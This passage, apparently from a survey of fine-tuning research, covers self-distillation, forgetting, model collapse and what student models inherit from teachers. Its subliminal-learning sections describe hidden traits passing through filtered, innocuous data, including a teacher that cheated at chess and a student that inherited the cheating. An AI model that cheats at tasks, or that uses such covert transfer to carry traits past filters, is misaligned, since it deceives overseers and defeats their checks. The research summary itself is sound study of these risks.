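Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, keep the training text on-policy throughout. They call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a name that Yang, Pang and colleagues had already given to rewriting. Each training step works as follows:

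1. The student sees only the instruction and writes a response.
2. A copy of the model, acting as teacher, also has the demonstration in its prompt. It writes nothing, but assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in the student's response.
3. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the question is which gas zinc gives off in hydrochloric acid, and the student writes "The reaction produces oxygen". The teacher has a demonstration that names hydrogen, so it gives "hydrogen" a high probability after "produces", and the student learns to do the same. The teacher's probabilities for the first three words are likely close to the student's, so training barely changes those. SFT would have trained the student to reproduce the demonstration's wording as well as its answer.

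Write x for the instruction, c for the demonstration and ŷ for the student's response. The loss used in the experiments is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the student's probability for that token minus the teacher's. SFT replaces the teacher's probability with 1 for the token in the demonstration and 0 for every other token.

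The teacher's parameters, θ̄, are a moving average of the student's. After step k,

$$\bar\theta_k=(1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta_{k-1}+\alpha\,\theta_k$$

With α at 0.01, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a teacher that never changed, which gave stable but worse results because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable because small random changes fed back into the next target and grew.

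Papers disagree about the direction in which to write the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues write the reverse direction, from student to teacher, but report that the forward direction shown above worked best. The difference matters when the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is only 0.64. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe a related method whose teacher receives feedback, such as an error message, instead of a demonstration. They also write the reverse KL, but train with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence.

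### What SDFT gained

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, medical questions, and choosing the right software tool for a request. They measured the model's earlier abilities by its average score on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

| New task | New task before training (%) | New task after SFT (%) | New task after SDFT (%) | Earlier abilities after SFT (%) | Earlier abilities after SDFT (%) |
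|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT did better than SFT on every task and caused almost no forgetting. A single model trained with SDFT on the three tasks in turn kept each skill while learning the next, whereas the SFT model's earlier skills quickly got worse. The quality of the teacher didn't fully explain the gains, because on tool use, training on responses written by the teacher beat ordinary SFT but did worse than SDFT.

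SDFT also helped with a reasoning model, Olmo 3 7B Think, when the medical demonstrations contained no long reasoning. SFT shortened the model's responses and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT kept most of the length and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

The method is slower than SFT because the student has to generate a response for every training example. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time. It also depends on the model's ability to use a demonstration in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT was worse than SFT for a 3B model, four points better at 7B and seven points better at 14B. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although their own prompts contained no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

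In a test with new facts, after training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% fully correctly and the SFT model 80%. This gap is less convincing because the SDFT teacher could read the Wikipedia article as well as the answer, while SFT used only the questions and answers. When the teacher's prompt included the answer but not the article, the student scored below 75%.

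Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a larger failure on recent news, where their models started with almost no correct answers. SFT raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 1.5% to 36.8%, while SDFT raised it to only 10.3%. If nearly all the student's attempts are wrong, the teacher's predictions mostly show how to continue wrong answers. They used the same learning rate for every method, which may have held SDFT back. In their tool-use test, SDFT lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 53% to 35%.

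Zhu and colleagues' method keeps the teacher that can read the demonstration, but applies it to the demonstration's text instead of the student's. The student still learns from prefixes it didn't write, but the target at each position gives some probability to reasonable alternatives. On the news questions, this method reached 38.0% with the same Qwen model. On tool use, it beat SFT for all four models tested and retained earlier abilities slightly better. Softer targets are therefore useful even when the student doesn't train on its own text.

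### The case that on-policy data prevents forgetting

SDFT grew out of earlier comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, and that forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. They argued that on-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model because it can only reinforce responses the model already produces. Chen, Razin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and also attributed the reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

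Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, offer a mathematical account. They imagine a model that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour otherwise. If the two never overlap and the model can already produce both perfectly, the SFT loss on new data alone, leaving out the part that β can't affect, is

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

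This is 0.69 when β is 0.5 and reaches zero only when β is zero, so SFT removes the old behaviour even though the model had nothing left to learn about it. They compare this with on-policy training, represented by the reverse KL towards a target that contains a share α of old behaviour:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The minimum is at β = α, so the old behaviour survives.

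The comparison is unfair because only the second target includes the old behaviour. The forward KL towards that target is also minimised at β = α, and the reverse KL towards purely new behaviour would drive β to zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that when a developer mixes old examples into the data, a practice called replay, SFT retains exactly the share mixed in. Their model also has no instructions. A real model can respond differently to a chemistry question and a request for a poem, so learning chemistry needn't reduce the probability of poems.

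Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, instead treat reasoning as a walk through a network of intermediate conclusions, with many easy steps and a few hard ones. Their self-distillation teacher gets a hint that covers only the hard steps, so training changes the student only at those steps. SFT trains on every step of a solution and can overwrite easy steps that an earlier task relied on. Uemura and Suzuki prove that their self-distillation preserves earlier tasks, assuming that related tasks never need different hard steps from the same point and that the pretrained model already handles the easy steps well. This protection depends on the hint being narrow, so the theorem doesn't directly cover SDFT, which gives its teacher a whole demonstration.

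### Forgetting less with a lower learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting came from the settings used for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried several learning rates and batch sizes and kept whichever did best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment and looked at another setting that was almost as good:

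| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use (%) | Earlier abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT, best on tool use | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SFT, gentler | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who chose a setting by the tool-use score alone would have given up those 9.27 points for one more correct answer.

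They found the same in Chen, Razin and colleagues' most extreme case, where Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MMLU questions. With the original settings, SFT gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 elsewhere. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, gained 12.0 and lost 1.2. In a similar test with a 1B model, GRPO still did better, gaining 8.7 points and losing 0.1, while SFT with the gentler settings gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

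To compare SFT and SDFT fairly, Joshi and colleagues chose each method's settings based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. They used a wider set of nine abilities, including maths and refusing harmful requests, and added a third task, questions from the American bar exam.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss of earlier abilities | SDFT gain | SDFT loss of earlier abilities |
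|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was about as good as SDFT. They estimate that training with SDFT takes 1.9 times the resources of SFT, which is lower than Shenfeld and colleagues' estimate.

So a model can learn without forgetting much even when its training data isn't on-policy, at least on tasks like these. On-policy data doesn't guarantee this either, since SDFT also forgot badly at high learning rates. But SDFT kept an advantage on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points in earlier abilities, SDFT gained up to 18.5 points there and SFT only up to 7.3. With the settings in the table, training on the bar exam lowered the model's score on competition maths by about 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT,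 although both methods lost about 23 points on IFEval.

SDFT was also more robust than SFT to the choice of settings. As the learning rate rose, its forgetting went from mild to severe more gradually, which gives developers more room for error. This matters because people often don't measure the abilities they might be losing, and Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training loss or in how far the parameters had moved. But checking needn't take many benchmarks, since three, covering knowledge, maths and refusals, led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

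Most of the lost points were on tests where the model had to write something. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8. The models may therefore have kept much of their knowledge and become worse at producing a usable answer.

The experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters that could already act as assistants, and taught them narrow skills. The results are weaker evidence about the large first round of SFT on a base model, which is meant to change the model's behaviour broadly.

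### Changing the data and keeping the loss

Karan and colleagues' main method takes rewriting further. They want responses that carry the same content as the demonstration but are otherwise what the student would write. If C is the set of acceptable responses and p the student's own distribution, the target is

$$p_C(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y'\in C}p(y')}\quad\text{for } y\in C$$

and zero for everything else. Of all the distributions that produce only acceptable responses, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the student's. Rejection sampling would draw from it directly, but it rarely finds anything on problems the student can't yet solve.

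They approximate it with an algorithm they call projection sampling. The student drafts part of a response with the demonstration in context. A program cuts the draft at a random point and has the student write a new ending, still with the demonstration in context. The program then compares how probable the two versions are without the demonstration, correcting for how likely the student was to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if that version does better in this comparison, and sometimes accepts it otherwise. After ten attempts, the student extends the draft by another block of tokens and the process repeats. The student then trains on the finished responses with the ordinary SFT loss.

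These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with the average of the five other benchmarks as the measure of earlier abilities:

| Training | Chemistry (%) | Earlier abilities after chemistry (%) | Medicine (%) | Earlier abilities after medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT on the original demonstrations | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT on simple rewrites | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
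| SFT after projection sampling | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| SDFT | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |

The extra sampling clearly helped on chemistry, but on medicine it was barely better than a simple rewrite. After medical training, the MMLU score was 61.4% with the original demonstrations, 57.1% with rewrites and 52.3% with projection sampling. Text closer to the student's own therefore protected maths but not general knowledge, a result that the averages obscure and that doesn't fit the on-policy account. Ordinary SFT reduced the GSM8K score from 91.8% to 36.4%, a drop so severe that a lower learning rate might have prevented much of it.

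The most striking gain came on competition maths, where the demonstrations were the dataset's existing worked solutions. Training the Qwen 2.5 3B base model on these lowered its accuracy from 31.5% to 24.3%. Training it on the same solutions after projection sampling raised its accuracy to 49.5%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Qwen 2.5 may have already seen maths benchmarks, so some of this gain may have been easy to achieve. The responses also had to suit the student model. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on responses sampled to suit Olmo, it did worse than with any of the other methods.

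Projection sampling takes a lot of compute, though a developer runs it only once, before training. The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the response's length. For the longest responses in these experiments, which are 1,856 tokens, the student generates at least 80 times as many tokens as the finished response contains.

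## What a model inherits from the model that taught it

A teacher model's responses show its skill, but they also contain its mistakes, refusals and stock phrases, and SFT trains the student to reproduce all of it. Some of the teacher's traits are easy to spot in the training data, but others can pass to the student through text that seems unrelated to them.

### The same instructions with different authors

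Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human and model responses to the instructions in Dolly. One training set kept the responses that Databricks employees wrote. In the single-source sets, one Llama 3.1 model generated all the responses. In the multi-source sets, a Llama model and three models from other developers each generated a quarter of them.

The models' responses averaged 243.2 tokens and the employees' 78.5. On a lexical diversity scale where 100 means no repeated wording, the employees scored 89.15 and the models 79.60. The real gap is probably smaller, for two reasons. First, the paper's scores for the twelve individual models average about 81.5. Second, according to its appendix, the scores measure repetition within single responses, and shorter responses have less room for repetition.

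Vocabulary growth is a fairer measure because it compares equal amounts of text. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted the curve V(n) = Kn^β, where V is the number of different words in n tokens. At a million tokens, their curves give about 64,000 different words for the employees and 43,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gap exists because many people with different interests wrote Dolly, and because their typos count as new words.

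The students were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its 70B version. Before training, the 8B student's median perplexity was 7.04 on the employees' responses, 2.60 on those of other small models and 1.32 on its own. The table shows what training did to it:

| Training responses | Original model's perplexity on the student's new responses | Student's perplexity on employees' responses | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
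| None | 1.30 | 8.33 | 0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B's | 1.26 | 11.04 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 8B's and three other models' | 1.38 | 6.88 | 0.159 |
| Databricks employees' | 2.68 | 4.34 | −0.013 |

Training on a single source made the student's output slightly more predictable and the student worse at predicting human writing. Using four sources reversed both effects. However, this student's single source was the same model as itself. Schaffelder and Gatt also generated the responses with settings that favour likely tokens, so training on those responses would narrow the student's output anyway. The 70B student gives a cleaner comparison, because its small teachers were all other models. Its perplexity on the employees' responses rose from 5.94 to 6.88 with one small teacher and fell to 5.11 with four.

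The last column measures how much more often the student, acting as a judge, chose summaries by the original Llama than summaries by three other models. After training on human data, the student chose every writer's summaries between 49% and 51% of the time, including the human ones, which it had chosen only 5% of the time before. The bias seems to be gone, but the student may have stopped distinguishing between the summaries. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first summary would get the same result. The 70B student is better evidence that human data reduces the bias, because its self-preference fell from 0.238 to 0.060 while it still clearly preferred some writers to others.

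Both students were already instruction-tuned, so these experiments show how Dolly changes a finished chat model, and a base model might respond differently. Fine-tuning on either human-written or synthetic demonstrations can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### How much variety one model loses

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in the 7B Olmo 3 models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. After SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning demonstrations from two teachers, the model's responses were 62% less diverse than the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks. A second model, which had further SFT on data from a wider range of sources, gave responses that were 38% less diverse than the base model's.

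This suggests that broader data preserves more variety, or even restores it. But the two models differed in more than the number of teachers. The second started from the first, and its new demonstrations left out the reasoning.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of different wrong answers from the base model. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval but only 38% on a set of Python problems. In creative writing, an LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But by one measure, 16 attempts at a story produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories with the base model and only about 2.6 with the finished models. A finished model is better for a user who wants one good story, but its lack of variety is a problem for a developer who wants 100,000 different stories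 for training.

### Training on model output again and again

If each model learns from the previous model's output, these losses can build up. Researchers call this model collapse. A simple example uses a bell curve in place of a language model. A program draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats the process with the new curve.

At each fit, the program estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's mean. The numbers are closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with n numbers the estimate is too low on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k rounds, the expected variance is

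$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With n and k both 100, this leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance.

The usual correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, keeps the average variance over many runs constant. But a typical run still keeps only about 36% of its variance, while a few runs with very high variance raise the average. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still goes to zero eventually with the corrected estimate. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so collapse is slower with large datasets.

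Rare features of the training data disappear first. Suppose one demonstration in 10,000 uses a particular idiom, and a model that copies these proportions perfectly writes 10,000 new demonstrations. The new set has a 37% chance of not containing the idiom at all, in which case a model trained only on that set could not learn it. By Suresh and colleagues' bound, an idiom that started with ten appearances has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds of generation and retraining.

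In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

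Their use of beam search to generate text probably exaggerated the effect. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it would reduce variety even if every model were a perfect copy of the one before.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss on the original kind of story rose every round. When they added the output to everything collected so far, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data here was synthetic.)

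They also proved a version of this for linear regression. Take the error of the first model as 1. The total error then depends on what happens to the data:

| Training data in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data of the original size | 1 | 100 |
| New synthetic data, i times the original size | 1/i | 5.2 |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | 1/i² | 1.63 |

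In the last case, the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The middle row shows that the error still grows without limit if the original data is gone, even with more data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, because it finds that mixing in real data doesn't remove the damage unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. Both results can be true, since that paper compares a mixed dataset with an equally large dataset of real examples and finds the mixed one worse. An error of 1.64 is bounded but still worse than 1. *Position* (2025), a paper on this dispute, adds that a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. When data accumulates, the error stays bounded even as the real share falls towards zero.

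One round of SFT on a teacher's responses resembles the first step of the replacing case. The student learns the teacher's version of how people respond, which is missing some of the rare responses. But the losses can't compound in a single round, and the base model still has what it learned from human text in pretraining. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a result that estimates from one round of purely synthetic data have twice the variance of estimates from the real data. That loss of precision is real, but much milder than the collapse into nonsense that repeated rounds can cause.

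A developer can use each model to write demonstrations for the next, as Meta did with Llama 3. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a loop of this kind in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. They kept all earlier data, restarted from the same initial model each time and had a stronger model check the answers. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B got better at skills it was already good at, such as questions about money, and worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. The researchers think this happens because a model that invents its own problems mostly produces ones it can already solve.

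An average score could easily hide this. Qwen 3 4B averaged 71.1% over four benchmarks before training, 71.5% after training on new data from a Self-Instruct method, and 71.9% after training on human data. When Luo and colleagues instead aimed the new problems at the model's weak skills, the average rose to 72.9%.

### Mistakes, refusals and stock phrases

A student is most likely to inherit mistakes that its teacher makes consistently. If a teacher adds the sides of a rectangle whenever someone asks for the area, the student can lower its loss by learning to do the same. Occasional slips in arithmetic follow no pattern, so the student can only memorise them one by one.

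Earlier results fit this explanation. Chandra and colleagues' student scored 8% on competition maths after training on thoroughly flawed solutions, compared with 23% after training on correct ones. Bansal and colleagues' students didn't pick up the extra faulty reasoning in solutions from a teacher that took less compute to run.

A student model can also inherit its teacher's refusals. The first Tülu model probably learned them from OpenAI's models, since it produced toxic text in only 0.1% of tests, compared with 76.9% for the model trained on human data.

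But a student may not inherit every kind of refusal. DeepSeek's R1 avoids many subjects that are politically sensitive in China. *R1dacted* (2025) tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses, using 10,030 prompts about such subjects, and found that the smaller models refused very few of them. DeepSeek's demonstrations were mostly about maths, code and other reasoning, so they probably contained few such refusals. In one of the rare refusals, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, although it was a fine-tuned version of another company's model.

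*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared two of these students, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. When both continued from the same opening sentences of reasoning, they refused in broadly similar patterns. They may have learned from R1 which openings lead to a refusal, but the evidence is thin.

A model can be identified by its stock phrases. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The differences were largely in word choice, but they persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. A developer therefore can't count on paraphrasing to remove a teacher model's style.

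Student models pick up these habits. Those trained by Gudibande and colleagues, for example, copied ChatGPT's frequent use of lists. In the preference leakage experiments, a classifier correctly identified which teacher's student had written a response 82.4% of the time.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger kind of inheritance in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

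1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the original model trains on the remaining responses with ordinary SFT, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

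The student names cats far more often than before, although it trained only on numbers. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning.

Training on numbers alone doesn't explain the preference for owls, because the preference doesn't appear when the teacher has a neutral prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original work, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers contained a code that any model could read, the Qwen model should have learned the preference too.

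Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The prompt about cats shifts these activations in a fairly consistent direction. For unrelated prompts x, the average shift is

$$v=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{cat prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\right]$$

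where h stands for the activations. The shift makes the model more likely to talk about cats and also slightly changes which random numbers it picks. A student with the same starting parameters can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, and the interest in cats comes with it. In a different model, the same changes in the numbers have no such connection to cats.

Their experiments support this. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and undoing it in a trained student removed more than half. They could also predict which animal preferences would pass to students. Adding the shift for raccoons or frogs directly to the original model didn't change its favourite animal, and students didn't pick up those preferences either.

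### How fragile the effect is

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small correction to each matrix of parameters. For a matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns, the fine-tuned version is

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and α sets the size of the correction. With a rank r of 8, the correction has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

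Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in Qwen 2.5 7B was strongest with low-rank training at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training.

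That is reassuring for developers who train all the parameters, but later experiments show that more than a preference for certain animals can pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen 3.6 model to count letters, then had it respond to ordinary Alpaca instructions. They removed every example that mentioned counting or spelling and trained a copy of the original model on 11,000 of the rest.

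| Model | Letter-counting accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3 |
| Student trained on the original model's responses | 26.6 |
| Student trained on the letter-counting teacher's responses | 44.1 |
| The letter-counting teacher | 97.6 |

The student reached 59.8% with LoRA applied only to the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. This experiment is the closest of the set to everyday SFT because its data was normal requests and responses.

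In another experiment, the teacher cheated whenever it played chess against a computer opponent. A student trained only on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the habit. The cheating teacher's student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for many tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. All of the students were trained with LoRA, so these experiments don't refute Nief and colleagues.

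Other findings make the effect harder to predict. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favours emerald might produce a student that prefers a different green. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, so a shared starting model may not be strictly necessary.

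### What a content filter misses

A content filter can remove toxic text or wrong answers, but every response in these experiments was acceptable. No rule about what a list of random numbers may contain would detect a love of cats, and a person reading the responses wouldn't notice anything either.

Developers may be able to filter by token instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens. Masking these tokens mostly stopped the transfer. But a developer has to suspect the trait already, because finding the tokens requires comparing the teacher with a version that lacks it.

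A developer can also test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using it, test the student afterwards, or choose a teacher built on a different base model. The drawback of a different base model is that students often learn more easily from text that resembles their own. This choice matters less when the teacher is large and the student is small, because they usually have different starting parameters even when they come from the same company. The risk is greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model and then uses it to write demonstrations for a fresh copy of the same base model.

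An LLM judge used to select responses could pass its own traits to the student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained only on their own responses, scored by a judge with a hidden trait, and in some settings they still picked up the trait. Those students were trained with reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have run the same test on rejection sampling followed by SFT. The same thing could plausibly happen there, because the student also learns from responses chosen using the judge's scores.

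### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

A student sometimes outperforms its teacher, even though SFT trains it to match the teacher. The simplest reason is that the student has a stronger base model. NVIDIA's early Nemotron-4 model outperformed Mixtral, its teacher, partly because it had learned more in pretraining. Demonstrations mainly need to show such a student how to respond.

A student can also do better by making its teachers' mistakes less often. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They attribute this to sampling at a low temperature, a setting that makes likely choices even likelier. At temperature T, the probability of move i becomes

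$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that players in some position make the best move 40% of the time and each of three different blunders 20% of the time. A model that copies them exactly, sampled at a temperature of 1, also plays the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.7% at 0.1, because lowering the temperature favors the most common move, and the players agree on the best move more often than on any one blunder.

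Majority voting fails if most players make the same blunder. It therefore works poorly on responses from a single teacher, which often repeats its mistakes from one response to the next. Voting also reduces variety, which matters little for a chess move but a great deal for a collection of stories.

Using several teachers also helps when they know different things. If one teacher is good at chemistry and another at law, a student that learns each subject from the right teacher will be better overall than either. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this advantage skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, the averaging out of mistakes. They also describe skill generalisation, where a student combines what it learned from different teachers to do something none of them could. In experiments with simulated experts, they found that several kinds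 of diversity in the data helped the model to outperform its sources. NVIDIA used a different teacher for each domain in Nemotron 3 Ultra, which could bring the advantage of skill selection if each teacher is the right one for its domain.

The most dependable way to train a student that exceeds its teacher is to check the teacher's answers with something other than the teacher. If a teacher solves 30% of a set of problems at each attempt and a program verifies the answers, the student can train entirely on correct answers, even though most of the teacher's answers were wrong. The check adds information that the teacher didn't have. According to *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), selection by a verifier can also prevent model collapse over repeated rounds of training.

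An imperfect check still helps if it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 30% of the answers are correct, and the check accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 56% of the accepted answers are correct. If the check accepts both at the same rate, selection shrinks the dataset without raising the share of correct answers.

Selection can't help with a problem the teacher never solves, and it is much less useful for a letter of condolence than for a program, because no test can identify the best of eight letters. A judge has to choose, so the student will learn to write the kind of letter the judge picks.
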